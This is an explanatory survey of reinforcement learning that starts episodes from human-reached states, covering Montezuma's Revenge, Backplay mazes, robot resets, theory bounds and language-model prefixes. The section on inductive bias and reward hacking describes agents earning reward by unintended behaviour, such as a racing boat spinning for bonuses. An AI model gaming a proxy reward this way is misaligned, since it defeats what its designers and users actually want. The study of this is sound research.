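# Starting exploration from human-reached states in games, robotics and language models

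## What does it mean to start exploration from states a human has reached?

Starting exploration from human-reached states is a training technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Normally, every attempt begins at the start of the task, such as the first screen of a game, a robot arm at rest, or a mathematics problem with no working. With this technique, the program instead starts partway through, at a point a person has already reached. Researchers have applied it to video games, simulated robots and, more recently, language models, which continue a solution that a human began.

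The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each moment the environment is in some state. For an Atari game, the state is the content of the console's memory, and for a language model, it is the problem plus all the text written so far. When the agent takes an action, the state changes and the agent may receive a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a start state to an ending, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) also includes the start-state distribution in the definition of a task. This distribution is the set of states from which episodes begin, with the probability of each.

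Training tries to raise the expected return of the policy π, which researchers write as J(π). Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The start-state distribution ρ determines how the first state s₀ is drawn, the policy selects each action, r is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. Because the formula includes ρ, changing the start states changes the training objective, even if the game's rules and reward stay the same. The usual practice is to train with a different start-state distribution and then test the finished policy from the ordinary start.

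### The exploration problem

An agent can learn only from rewards it happens to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a labyrinth of rooms, the first reward is a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, then jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of reaching the key as the product of the chances of making each of these five moves, so each extra move reduces that chance by a further factor. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

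According to Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, two features of the game make the problem harder: the agent picks among 18 actions every four frames, and it loses nothing by standing still. In Pong, by contrast, an idle player soon loses points, which at least teaches the agent to move.

A sparse reward arrives only at rare moments, such as when the task is completed. Adding smaller rewards along the way can help, but it can also teach the wrong behavior. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that has to slide a ring down over a peg. If the reward measures how close the ring is to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top.

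Language models face the same obstacle. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a set of mathematics questions. It produced no correct answer on more than half of them. The common training rule compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at that problem. When all attempts fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Adding bonuses for more random output made the model's word choice increasingly random, but the share of solvable problems stayed close to that of plain training. A stronger model would solve more of this set, but problems on which all its attempts failed would still contribute nothing to the update.

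### Where start states come from

Another option is to reset the environment, which means placing it directly in a chosen state instead of playing until that state is reached. In the literature, the chosen state comes from four main sources.

A person can supply a success by playing the game, steering the robot or writing the solution. The record of that success is called a demonstration, and training episodes start from states along it. A language model starts from a prefix, which is the first part of a written solution, and has to continue it.

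The agent can also supply its own start states by storing states it has reached and returning to them. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a system built for hard Atari games that keeps an archive of these states. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) use a lighter version, in which a tenth of the agent's experience begins from remembered states and the rest from the ordinary start. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the idea to language models, taking its prefixes from correct reasoning that models generated. One reason it gives is that methods built on hints need solutions from a human or a more capable teacher model.

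A third possibility is to work backwards from the goal. Florensa and colleagues put the robot in a state where the task is already complete, let it make short random movements, and use the states it reaches as new starting points. As the policy improves, they repeat this from states farther from the goal.

Finally, a script can generate all the start states without any human demonstrations. In OmniReset, a method by Yin and colleagues, the user specifies an object to move, a set of goal positions and a working area. The program then produces states in which the gripper is somewhere in the area, close to the object, holding it, or touching it near the goal. Training draws from the whole collection in no particular order.

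Only demonstration states are human-reached. The other sources matter here as comparisons, because they help to separate what a human contributes from what any well-placed start would contribute. They also ask for different things:

| Source of start states | Resettable simulator | Known goal | Reversible dynamics | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | Yes | No | No | Yes, states are enough |
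| The agent's own archive | Usually; a policy trained to return can replace it | No | No | No |
| Steps backwards from a goal | Yes | Yes, one finished state | Yes | No |
| Scripted generation | Yes | Yes, a set of goal positions | No | No |

Dynamics are reversible if the agent can get from the goal back to the ordinary start states, as well as from those states to the goal. Without reversibility, random movements away from the goal never reach the states where the task begins. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) gives breakable objects as an example of irreversible dynamics.

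The need for a simulator keeps these methods off physical machines. A simulator can save its internal state and restore it instantly. On a real robot, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out, returning even to the usual starting state takes either a hard-coded routine or a person who puts things back by hand. Language models have almost no need for a simulator, since a state is only text and anyone can paste in a prefix.

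### Resets and imitation

A demonstration often records the person's actions as well as the states, and the older way to use one is to copy the actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of this imitation, trains a network to output the action the human took in each recorded state. The network does badly in nearby states that the human never visited, and without further adjustment it cannot become better than the person it copies.

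A reset uses the demonstrator's states but not the demonstrator's actions. From the start point on, the agent's own policy chooses every action, and training reinforces those choices according to the reward. Salimans and Chen's network has a memory, so they replay a short stretch of the demonstration before handing over control, then exclude that stretch from the training data. Similarly, Qu and colleagues give the model the beginning of a human solution but never reward it in training for reproducing those words.

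Cloning needs many good demonstrations, whereas Salimans and Chen could work from a single one, and their agent ended with a higher score than the demonstration. But cloning doesn't require anything of the environment, so someone with thousands of recordings and no way to restore a saved state can still use it, though they can't use resets.

Resets still expose the agent to human influence. Hosu and Rebedea expected critics to call human start points a "deus ex-machina" intervention. They answered that a saved position gives the agent no understanding of the game, but conceded that the human had used common sense to get there, so some of this knowledge reaches the agent indirectly. The concession seems more important than the answer, because a saved game in which the character already holds a key in a particular room reflects decisions about where to go and what to pick up that the agent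 never has to make.

### Inductive bias and reward hacking

Many policies may solve a task equally well, but training produces only one of them. An inductive bias is a feature of the training method that makes some solutions more likely to be learned than others that score as well. For example, in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996) trained a small wheeled robot to shoot a ball into a goal. With a discount factor of 0.999, the robot took many steps to make sure of its shot. With 0.6, it shot immediately from the same position. Strictly, the discount factor changes how the return is calculated, but either style can score as many goals as the other, and a setting unrelated to football determined which one the robot learned.

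Start states can act as such a bias when the learner is imperfect. Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced the term "restart distribution" for start states that the trainer chooses. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, they note that some policy is best from every state at once, so a perfect learner would end up equally good whichever states it began from. They add that real learners search a restricted class of policies, and the best policy in that class from the chosen start states may do poorly from the ordinary start state.

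Reward hacking is a different trouble, in which the agent earns high reward by behaviour that the designers of the reward did not intend. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items when it should be following the course. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what people want, from the proxy reward that training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

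$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

For the boat, π finishes the race and π′ spins. The definition concerns what is possible, and it is very easy to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose actions with some randomness, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of the functions is constant. Even when a hack exists in this sense, whether a given agent will find it depends on where the agent explores, and so partly on where its episodes begin.

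### Early history

Asada and colleagues were choosing start states in the 1990s. At first they placed the simulated robot and the ball at arbitrary positions. The robot drove off the field without scoring in almost every attempt, and it had still not learned the task after a week of computing. They then started the robot where the goal looked large in its camera, and moved on to positions where the goal looked medium and then small once the robot's estimates of its future reward had settled. They called this learning from easy missions. They estimated the worst case for an idealised chain with m possible actions and k steps to the goal. Starting from the far end, the robot would need about m^k trials to reach the goal for the first time. Starting near the goal and working outwards, it would need about m × k trials to learn the whole chain. Even using only the easy starts worked much better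 than arbitrary placement. The trained policy scored in about 60 per cent of nearly 100 trials on the physical robot.

No human had played up to those positions. The experimenters could rank them because they knew what the goal looked like from nearby, which isn't possible in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, with dozens of rooms and no single visible target. Hosu and Rebedea instead saved 100 positions from a person's play in each of two games. Other researchers already tested Atari agents from random points in human games, a measure known as "human starts", and Hosu and Rebedea adapted the practice for training. Whenever an episode ended, the program restored one of the 100 positions at random, and the agent played on for at most 30 seconds of game time. They reasoned that some positions would be close enough to a reward for the agent to reach it through random actions, and that it could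 build on that.

After 50 million frames, the agent averaged 379.1 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 177.1 for random play. On Private Eye, a detective game with many penalties, it averaged 1,264.4 against −41. The tests also began at positions humans had reached, though not the ones used in training, so these scores do not show that the agent could play either game from the beginning. The agent learned to collect nearby rewards but not to avoid monsters, because losing a life leaves the score unchanged.

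Hosu and Rebedea also fed the recorded human play, including the actions, directly to the learning algorithm, and the resulting agent scored 218 points on Montezuma's Revenge. This result favours resets, but the comparison is rough because this second agent trained for only 15 million frames.

Their method chose start points in no particular order, so a position one jump from a reward was as likely to come up on the first day of training as on the last. Two years later Salimans and Chen, and independently Resnick and colleagues with Backplay, started near the end of a demonstration and gradually moved the start point back. Salimans and Chen judged this ordering vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration, though the 2016 scores suggest it matters less than that. *Gen2Dex* (2026), a robotics paper, supports a view between these two. It compares start points on ten simulated manipulation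 tasks, using computer-generated videos as demonstrations, with no human performing the task. Training from the ordinary start solved two tasks, starting from random frames of the demonstration solved five, and working backwards from the end solved nine.

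## Why does starting close to success speed up learning?

An agent that starts close to success needs only a few lucky guesses in a row to earn its first reward. Once it has learned those last few actions, it can start a little earlier, where it needs luck only for the actions it hasn't learned yet. How much this speeds up learning depends on the task. The clearest case is a toy problem small enough to work out by hand.

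### The blind cliff walk

The blind cliff walk is a row of N states along the edge of a cliff. In each state, one action takes the agent to the next state and the other sends it over the edge, which ends the episode. The only reward comes at the far end. Nothing the agent learns in one state carries over to another.

Suppose that N = 20 and the agent picks either action with probability one half until it succeeds. Suppose also that one success is enough for it to permanently learn every action that led there. Starting from the first state, the agent has to guess 20 actions correctly in a row. Its first success takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 attempts on average, or about 2.1 million steps, since most attempts end after a step or two.

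If the agent instead starts in the last state, it has one action to guess, which takes two attempts on average. It then starts one state earlier, where it again has one action to guess, followed by one it already knows. Each of the 20 start points takes two attempts, so learning the whole walk takes about 40. From a start point k states from the end, the agent spends an average of one step on falls and k steps on the successful walk. Over all 20 start points, this adds up to 230 steps. With N start points, the total is N(N + 3)/2, which grows with the square of N.

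On the same assumptions, a third option is to start each attempt at a random state of the demonstration:

| N | Attempts from the first state | Attempts from random demonstration states | Attempts with the start moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 68 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 236 | 40 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 504 | 60 |

A real learner raises the probability of rewarded actions a little at a time rather than fixing an action after one success, so it needs more attempts than the hand calculation gives. Salimans and Chen therefore ran a standard policy gradient optimiser, which learns this way, on cliff walks of different lengths. They counted the steps it needed to learn a policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. As in the hand calculation, the count grew exponentially with N when starting from the first state and quadratically when the start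 moved back.

Asada and colleagues estimated this saving for their idealised chain. A learner that always starts from the first state must get all 20 guesses right in one attempt, so their probabilities multiply, while moving the start lets it learn them one at a time. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) states the general condition that training in stages is more efficient if and only if the stages together need fewer samples than learning the final policy directly.

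The cliff walk exaggerates the problem, though, because each fall shows that the other action was correct. An agent that remembered its falls could cross from the first state in at most 21 attempts, without a demonstration. The number of attempts grows exponentially for learners that change their behaviour only when they receive a reward.

A long task does not have to be exponentially hard either. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses a series of movements and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. Training time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions but not with the number of time steps. In that model only the sum of the movements matters, so a later step can correct a bad one, whereas on the cliff one wrong step ends the episode.

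Distance from the target still matters a great deal in their model. Let d be the distance between the target and the place where the untrained agent ends up on average, measured in units of the target's effective size. When d is large, training time grows roughly as

$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}.$$

Starting the agent nearer to the target reduces d. Reducing d from 6 to 3 cuts training time by a factor of roughly 100,000.

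### Backplay's theorem

Resnick and colleagues proved a result of the same kind for Backplay. Their agent moves around a network of connected points and pays a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches a target. Let M be the largest distance between points in the network, counted in steps, α the probability that a single step brings the agent closer to the target, and m the number of steps by which Backplay moves the start point back each time. The amount of experience needed is

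$$O\!\left(\frac{M^2}{m}\,\alpha^{-m}\right) \text{ with Backplay, and } \Omega\!\left(M\,\alpha^{-M/2}\right) \text{ from the ordinary start.}$$

O gives an upper limit on how fast the amount of training needed grows, Ω gives a lower limit, and both leave out constant factors. The important difference is in the exponent. The trainer chooses m and can keep it small, but the problem determines M. With α = 1/3, M = 20 and m = 1, the two expressions come to 1,200 and about 1.2 million. With m = 5, the first rises to 19,440, so moving the start back in large jumps loses part of the gain.

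The proof follows the same logic as the cliff walk. An agent that starts m steps from the target has a chance of at least α^m of walking straight there, so it succeeds after about α^−m attempts, each at most M steps long. The success gives it a usable estimate of its starting point's value. The proof then treats that point as part of the target, which shortens the remaining distance by one, and repeats the argument. The first round accounts for most of the steps because it covers the longest distance. Each stretch therefore takes about M × α^−m steps to learn, and multiplying this by the number of stretches, M/m, gives the first bound. For the second bound, Resnick and colleagues use known results on how long a random walk takes to first cover the full distance M.

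The theorem relies on two strong assumptions: a point's value depends only on its distance from the target, and so does the agent's chance of getting closer. Together they reduce the network to a straight line, with no dead ends or traps that look close to the target. The theorem also covers only the estimation of values for a fixed policy. Resnick and colleagues left open whether the practical gains come from better value estimates, better policy updates or both.

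The exponential lower bound needs a further condition that is missing from the theorem. The bound makes sense when random steps lead away from the target much more often than towards it. On a line where each step is equally likely to go either way, a randomly moving agent covers a distance M in about M² steps, so starting close to the target can't save exponentially many steps.

The same analysis explains why random start points along the demonstration are slower than a moving window. From a random point, the chance of reaching the target is

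$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^M\right) \approx \frac{\alpha}{M}$$

when α is small. Nearly all the early successes come from the point right next to the target, and that point comes up only once in M draws. A moving window puts the agent there every time. Later in training, many draws land on stretches that the agent already knows, which teach it nothing. The total comes to order M³/α for random starts against M²/α for a window with m = 1, a difference of a factor of M. In the cliff walk table, too, the ratio between the last two columns grows roughly in proportion to N.

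In practice the penalty can be smaller. In Resnick and colleagues' maze experiments, both methods found a path within five steps of the shortest on more than 90 per cent of mazes, although the moving window learned faster. The penalty is probably smaller because a neural network can apply what it learns in one square to similar squares nearby, which the analysis doesn't allow for.

### Starting where a good policy goes

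The older theory concerns which fixed set of start states makes learning reliable. In 2002, Kakade and Langford considered a chain on which two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards the goal. Random play on a chain of n states takes an average of 3(2^n − n − 1) steps to reach the goal. For n = 50 that is on the order of 10^15 steps, and until the agent reaches the goal it has no information about how to improve.

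Their second example has only two states. The agent begins by spending 80 per cent of its time in the first and 20 per cent in the second. As it learns to collect a small reward in the first state, it visits the second less and less, until it spends as few as one step in ten million there. The better reward depends on what it does in the second state, so its performance stays flat for a very long time. Starting some episodes in the second state would prevent this.

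Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, starts episodes from a restart distribution μ that spreads more evenly over the states. The method relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking that action than from following its current policy π. In each round, a learning routine proposes a policy π′ that usually picks actions with large advantages. The algorithm estimates the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits when it starts from μ. If the average is too small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it blends a little of the new policy into the old one, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

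$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,\pi + w\,\pi'$$

The small weight makes the method conservative. π′ may be worse than π in some states, so switching to it completely could lose more than it gains. Kakade and Langford give a formula for w under which, with high probability, every update improves the return from μ. The algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² proposals, where R is the largest possible reward and ε measures how far the routine's proposals fall short of the best available. The number of states doesn't appear in this limit.

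Neither does μ, but the quality of the final policy does depend on it. Let δ be the largest average advantage still available when the algorithm stops, and let ρ be the ordinary start-state distribution. With returns scaled by 1 − γ, the final policy falls short of an optimal policy π* by at most

$$J_\rho(\pi^*) - J_\rho(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

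Here d(s) is the share of time the optimal policy spends in state s when it begins from the ordinary start, with later steps counting for less. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call the last factor the distribution mismatch coefficient. If an optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in a state where only one training episode in a thousand begins, the coefficient is at least 100. If the policy passes through a state where no training episode begins, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens on the cliff walk when every episode begins at the first state.

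Agarwal and colleagues proved that for the simplest policy gradient method, the number of updates that guarantees a near-optimal policy grows with the square of this coefficient. They also showed that without good coverage, the gradient can be tiny while the policy is still far from optimal. On a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, where the policy gives the correct action a probability below one quarter everywhere, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 100, that bound is about 10^−12, so a method that stops when the gradient is small would stop too early.

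As on the cliff walk, a different learner can avoid the problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms built to explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain in polynomial time from the ordinary start. But these algorithms only work on problems small enough for the program to list every state, which is impossible for all the screens in an Atari game or all possible pages of text. The guarantee for the natural policy gradient, a more refined update rule, has no mismatch coefficient if the update is computed with the exact advantage of every action in every state. The coefficient returns when the program has to approximate the advantages, as any neural network does.

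Kakade and Langford suggested choosing μ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, and a demonstration can supply that knowledge. People rarely play optimally, but the argument behind the bound also works with the demonstrator's policy in place of π*. Start states that cover the demonstrator's route therefore support a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the demonstrator. Whether it does better depends on what it finds around that route.

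Covering the whole route may not be necessary. In an experiment in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), the program also had to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Restarts from a subset of the expert's states, taken from short recordings, worked about as well as restarts from all of them, but restarts from a subset taken from long recordings failed to solve the task. The mismatch coefficient can't explain why the short-recording subset worked, since any gap in coverage counts as a failure under that measure.

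### The same argument for language models

*Reuse your FLOPs* compares training with prefixes to ordinary training in a worst case. For some reward and starting model, training with prefixes beats ordinary training by almost the full range of the score, unless ordinary training samples on the order of e^H answers. Here H is the length of an answer in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. With prefixes, the model learns the correct tokens in reverse order, first completing the longest prefixes and then shorter ones. By the time it trains on a short prefix, it can already finish the answer from a later point.

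A second result in the same paper is that the guarantee weakens as the policy that would write the prefixes gets further from the starting model, meaning that the model was less likely to write them itself. If the prefixes come from the model's own correct answers, found within R attempts per problem, that distance grows only with the logarithm of R. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so even a very rare success adds little distance. This limit doesn't apply to a human-written solution, because the model's chance of writing it may have been far below one in a million. Both results assume that all the prefixes come from correct solutions, and that some policy within the model's reach would reproduce those solutions.

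A human prefix is one of several ways to speed up learning by shortening the distance to a reward. Another is to train on short tasks first and then lengthen them, with the model starting each task from the beginning instead of continuing human text. *h1* (2025) analyses this approach for tasks with many steps, where the model receives a reward only if the final answer is right. Training directly on tasks of H steps needs batches that grow exponentially with H, while starting with short tasks needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially, under a mild condition on how fast the learning signal fades.

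### What resets can and cannot guarantee

Recent theory distinguishes two kinds of simulator access. A local simulator lets the agent return to any state it has already visited, as Go-Explore does. μ-resets let it start from states drawn from a distribution that someone else has chosen, such as the states in a demonstration.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) showed that a local simulator, which lets an agent return to states it has already visited, makes some problems learnable under much weaker assumptions than before. These include problems whose observations mix a small hidden state with irrelevant background changes. By returning to the same state many times, the agent can see the range of outcomes that one action produces, and so separate a good action from a lucky result. This benefit has little to do with being close to a reward.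 The paper's most general algorithm needs few episodes but too much computation to be practical. The paper also gives a faster algorithm that needs stronger assumptions.

The results for policies are less encouraging. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved that neither a local simulator nor μ-resets is enough in general to find the best policy in a given set when the set might not contain an optimal one. This is true even when μ covers the state space well.

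They also examined policy search by dynamic programming, a formal version of moving the start backwards. It learns what to do at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, using μ-resets to reach each step. Its guarantee requires the set of policies to be complete. This means that for every policy in the set, the set also contains the policy that makes the best choice at any one step, given how the first policy acts afterwards. Without completeness, both this method and conservative policy iteration can fail even when the set contains an optimal policy, because errors build up. If the agent's late actions are slightly wrong, a different earlier action may become best, and the set may contain no policy that takes it.

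*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a task where working backwards fails. The agent has to enter a hidden sequence of actions, as with a combination lock. The task has both real and decoy states, and the agent's observations don't directly label which is which. In the last part of the task, every policy earns zero reward from a decoy, so practising there teaches the agent nothing about the sequence. The agent therefore has to guess from the ordinary start, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

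States from a successful demonstration can't be decoys of this sort, because at least one sequence of actions leads from them to a reward. This gives human-reached states an advantage over start states that merely cover much of the environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that combining both kinds of access is enough for problems with a small hidden state behind complex observations, if μ meets a stricter standard of coverage. All these failures are worst cases built for a proof, and the results of moving start points in real games suggest that they are not typical.

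### Where the gain disappears

An easier start helps little when rewards are frequent. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent and rare rewards in a simple model where the agent has to hit a target. With frequent rewards, training time grew only with the logarithm of the initial error, so starting a hundred times further away made little difference and a curriculum brought marginal benefits. With rare rewards, training without a curriculum could fail altogether. In some cases the agent learned to do almost nothing instead of hitting the target, because effort was slightly penalized and it could reduce that penalty immediately. The curricula changed the amount of exploration and the variability of the task, not the start states, but an easier start addresses the same shortage of reward.

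The gain can also disappear when the ordinary start state is random, because a demonstration shows one route from one starting point and the finished policy may have to start somewhere else. Resnick and colleagues illustrate this with a binary tree, in which the agent starts at a random point in the bottom row and has to reach the top. Each point between the top and the bottom row has one branch up and two down, so random steps from there tend to lead away from the goal, as they do on Kakade and Langford's chain.

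Suppose the tree is ten levels deep. It has 2,047 points, including 1,024 possible starting points, and a demonstration passes through 11 of the 2,047. Half of the starting points lie on the other side of the tree, where the route to the top meets the demonstration only at the goal, so practice along the demonstration teaches the agent nothing about those routes. Averaged over all the starting points, about one of the ten moves to the top begins at a point on the demonstration. Resnick and colleagues conclude that a single demonstration does not speed up learning on average. In the terms of the older theory, the mismatch coefficient is infinite because an optimal policy visits many states where no training episode begins.

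This conclusion depends on the agent treating every point separately. A network whose input showed which neighbour was closer to the top might learn the rule "go up" from one demonstration and apply it from all 1,024 starting points. Language models show some transfer of this kind. *Reuse your FLOPs* found that training only on problems with a prefix also improved a model's results on the same problems without one, which a learner that stored a separate entry for each state could not do.

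## How well do restarts from human play work in games?

In theory, restarts from human play help most on long tasks where rewards are rare and one mistake can end the attempt. Salimans and Chen trained an agent on one such task, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using a single recording of human play. The agent scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result. But the score fell sharply when they interfered with the agent's controls, and the method failed on two other Atari games.

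### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration themselves. They were novices at the game, so they used a tool that let them rewind it and correct their mistakes. The recording lasts about 15 minutes and ends with a score of 71,500 points. They couldn't have scored that high without the tool, though experts report scores more than ten times as high without one.

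Their algorithm keeps track of a reset point τ, which is a moment in the demonstration. At first τ is at the very end. A set of 1,024 programs, called workers, play the game in parallel with the same policy, and training repeats these steps:

1. Each worker picks a start point at random from a small window of time steps, running from τ − D to τ. The window adds some variety to the start states.
2. The worker restores the game at that start point and fills the network's memory with the K steps of the demonstration that led up to it.
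3. From there, the agent's policy chooses every action until the episode ends.
4. The worker counts the episode as a success if the agent earned at least as many points as the demonstrator did from the same start point onwards.
5. A central optimiser updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. It masks the K demonstration steps, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.
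6. If at least 20 per cent of the episodes were successes, the optimiser moves τ back by a fixed number of steps.

Training ends when τ reaches the beginning of the game. Step 4 compares only points, so the agent can leave the demonstrator's route. Because the threshold is 20 per cent, the agent can still be failing four times out of five when the start point moves. It continues to practise the later part of the game after the move, since an episode that starts earlier also passes through that part if the agent survives.

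The run took two weeks on 128 GPUs and about 50 billion frames, a thousand times as many as Hosu and Rebedea used. The finished agent played for about 12 minutes. It followed the demonstration for much of the game, but it collected more diamonds and used a reappearing key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. In their list of earlier results, the best agent without a demonstration scored 6,600, and the two best that learned by imitating people scored 29,384 and 41,098. These comparisons are loose because each team added a different amount of randomness to its agent's actions.

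Salimans and Chen could not say how reliable the method was because training took too many resources for repeated runs. In a blog post about the same work, they add that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed to converge. The 74,500 points therefore show what the method can achieve, but not what to expect from a single run.

Atari games are also deterministic, so the same actions at the same moments always produce the same game, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced a test for this called sticky actions, in which the game has a fixed chance at every frame of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one. When that chance was 25 per cent, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000. When Salimans and Chen instead replaced 1 per cent of its actions with random ones, each held for four steps, it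 averaged 8,400. The same disturbances also lowered human scores, though by less. Making the agent wait for up to 30 steps at the start did little harm. The agent therefore seems to have learned more than a fixed sequence of actions, but it recovered poorly from disturbances during play.

### Gravitar and Pitfall

The same method did not work on Gravitar or Pitfall, and Salimans and Chen suggest two reasons. The first is that the agent almost never reaches exactly the states in the demonstration, because it chooses actions at a different rate from the human player and partly at random. When the start point moves back, the agent therefore has to recognise that the state it reaches is nearly the same as one it has already practised, which it managed to do on Montezuma's Revenge. The second reason is that Gravitar and Pitfall may be harder to read from the small grey images that the network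 receives. Salimans and Chen found the two games difficult to play from those images themselves, and larger networks helped somewhat.

The other reason is the amount of randomness in the policy. An agent must try new actions to keep learning, but if it does so too often, it can't get through a long game. Suppose a game needs 300 correct moves in a row and experimenting has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling each one. Even an agent that knew every move would then complete only about 5 per cent of its games, well below the 20 per cent threshold. Salimans and Chen had to tune this balance carefully for Montezuma's Revenge and found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall.

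More demonstrations might help with the first problem, because they show the agent more than one version of each stretch. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the original algorithm used only one because human recordings seemed expensive. Their own demonstrations came from a program's search and were easy to produce, so they used ten for each Atari game and picked one at random at the start of every episode. An earlier version of that work, *Go-Explore* (2019), kept a separate reset point and success rate for each demonstration. It used four demonstrations on shortened runs of Pitfall, and did not establish whether several would be enough for full-length runs.

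### Backplay in mazes

In Backplay, Resnick and colleagues move the agent's starting point away from the goal on a fixed schedule, regardless of its success rate. In their maze experiments, the agent begins fewer than four steps from the goal for the first 350 epochs, or rounds of training. It begins four to seven steps away for the next 350 and eight to 15 for the 350 after that, and the range keeps doubling in this way. From epoch 1,750 onwards, every episode begins at the ordinary start.

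All of Backplay's demonstrators were programs. The results are evidence about starting along a successful route, but not about what people in particular contribute.

Each of the 100 mazes was a 24-by-24 grid with 120 randomly placed walls. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.03 points per step, with a limit of 200 steps. A path-finding program supplied one demonstration per maze. The demonstrations followed the shortest path in one set of mazes and were five or ten steps too long in two other sets. The table gives the share of mazes on which the agent came within five steps of the shortest path after 2,000 epochs of training, with the average number of extra steps over all mazes in brackets.

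| Where training episodes began | Shortest demonstrations | Five steps too long | Ten steps too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks from the goal | 51% (63.4) | 77% (25.4) | 69% (39.8) |
| Anywhere on the demonstration | 91% (8.3) | 98% (2.0) | 98% (2.0) |
| Backplay's moving window | 100% (0.6) | 94% (7.9) | 99% (0.4) |

The random-walk row is Florensa and colleagues' reverse curriculum. Resnick and colleagues expected it to do poorly because random steps from a goal also lead into parts of a maze that the agent never has to cross. The large gap between this row and the two below it suggests that knowing a route helps a lot. By comparison, the order of the start points made little difference to the final result, and starting from random points on the demonstration did slightly better in the middle column.

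The order of start points did affect how quickly agents learned. With the shortest demonstrations, Backplay succeeded on most mazes by about epoch 1,800, while random start points took until about epoch 3,000 to reach a strong success rate over five runs. The table understates this difference because it shows the best run for every method except Backplay, whose runs were generally consistent.

Agents could also improve on a poor demonstration. Backplay found the shortest path on 54 per cent of mazes when the demonstrations were ten steps too long, against 31 per cent when they were perfect. This was probably because Resnick and colleagues kept the demonstrations the same length in all three sets, so the mazes with wasteful demonstrations had shorter true paths, which are easier to find. A network trained by behaviour cloning copied the demonstrations perfectly but did not improve on them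 after further training with rewards. No method produced an agent that could solve new mazes.

### Backplay in Pommerman

Pommerman is a four-player game on an 11-by-11 board, based on the console game Bomberman. Players start surrounded by walls and use bombs to break through the wooden ones. The last survivor wins. Resnick and colleagues' agent played against three copies of the program that had won a Pommerman competition in June 2018. The demonstrations came from games between copies of that program. Each game lasted at most 800 steps, and the agent received 1 point for a win and −1 for any other result.

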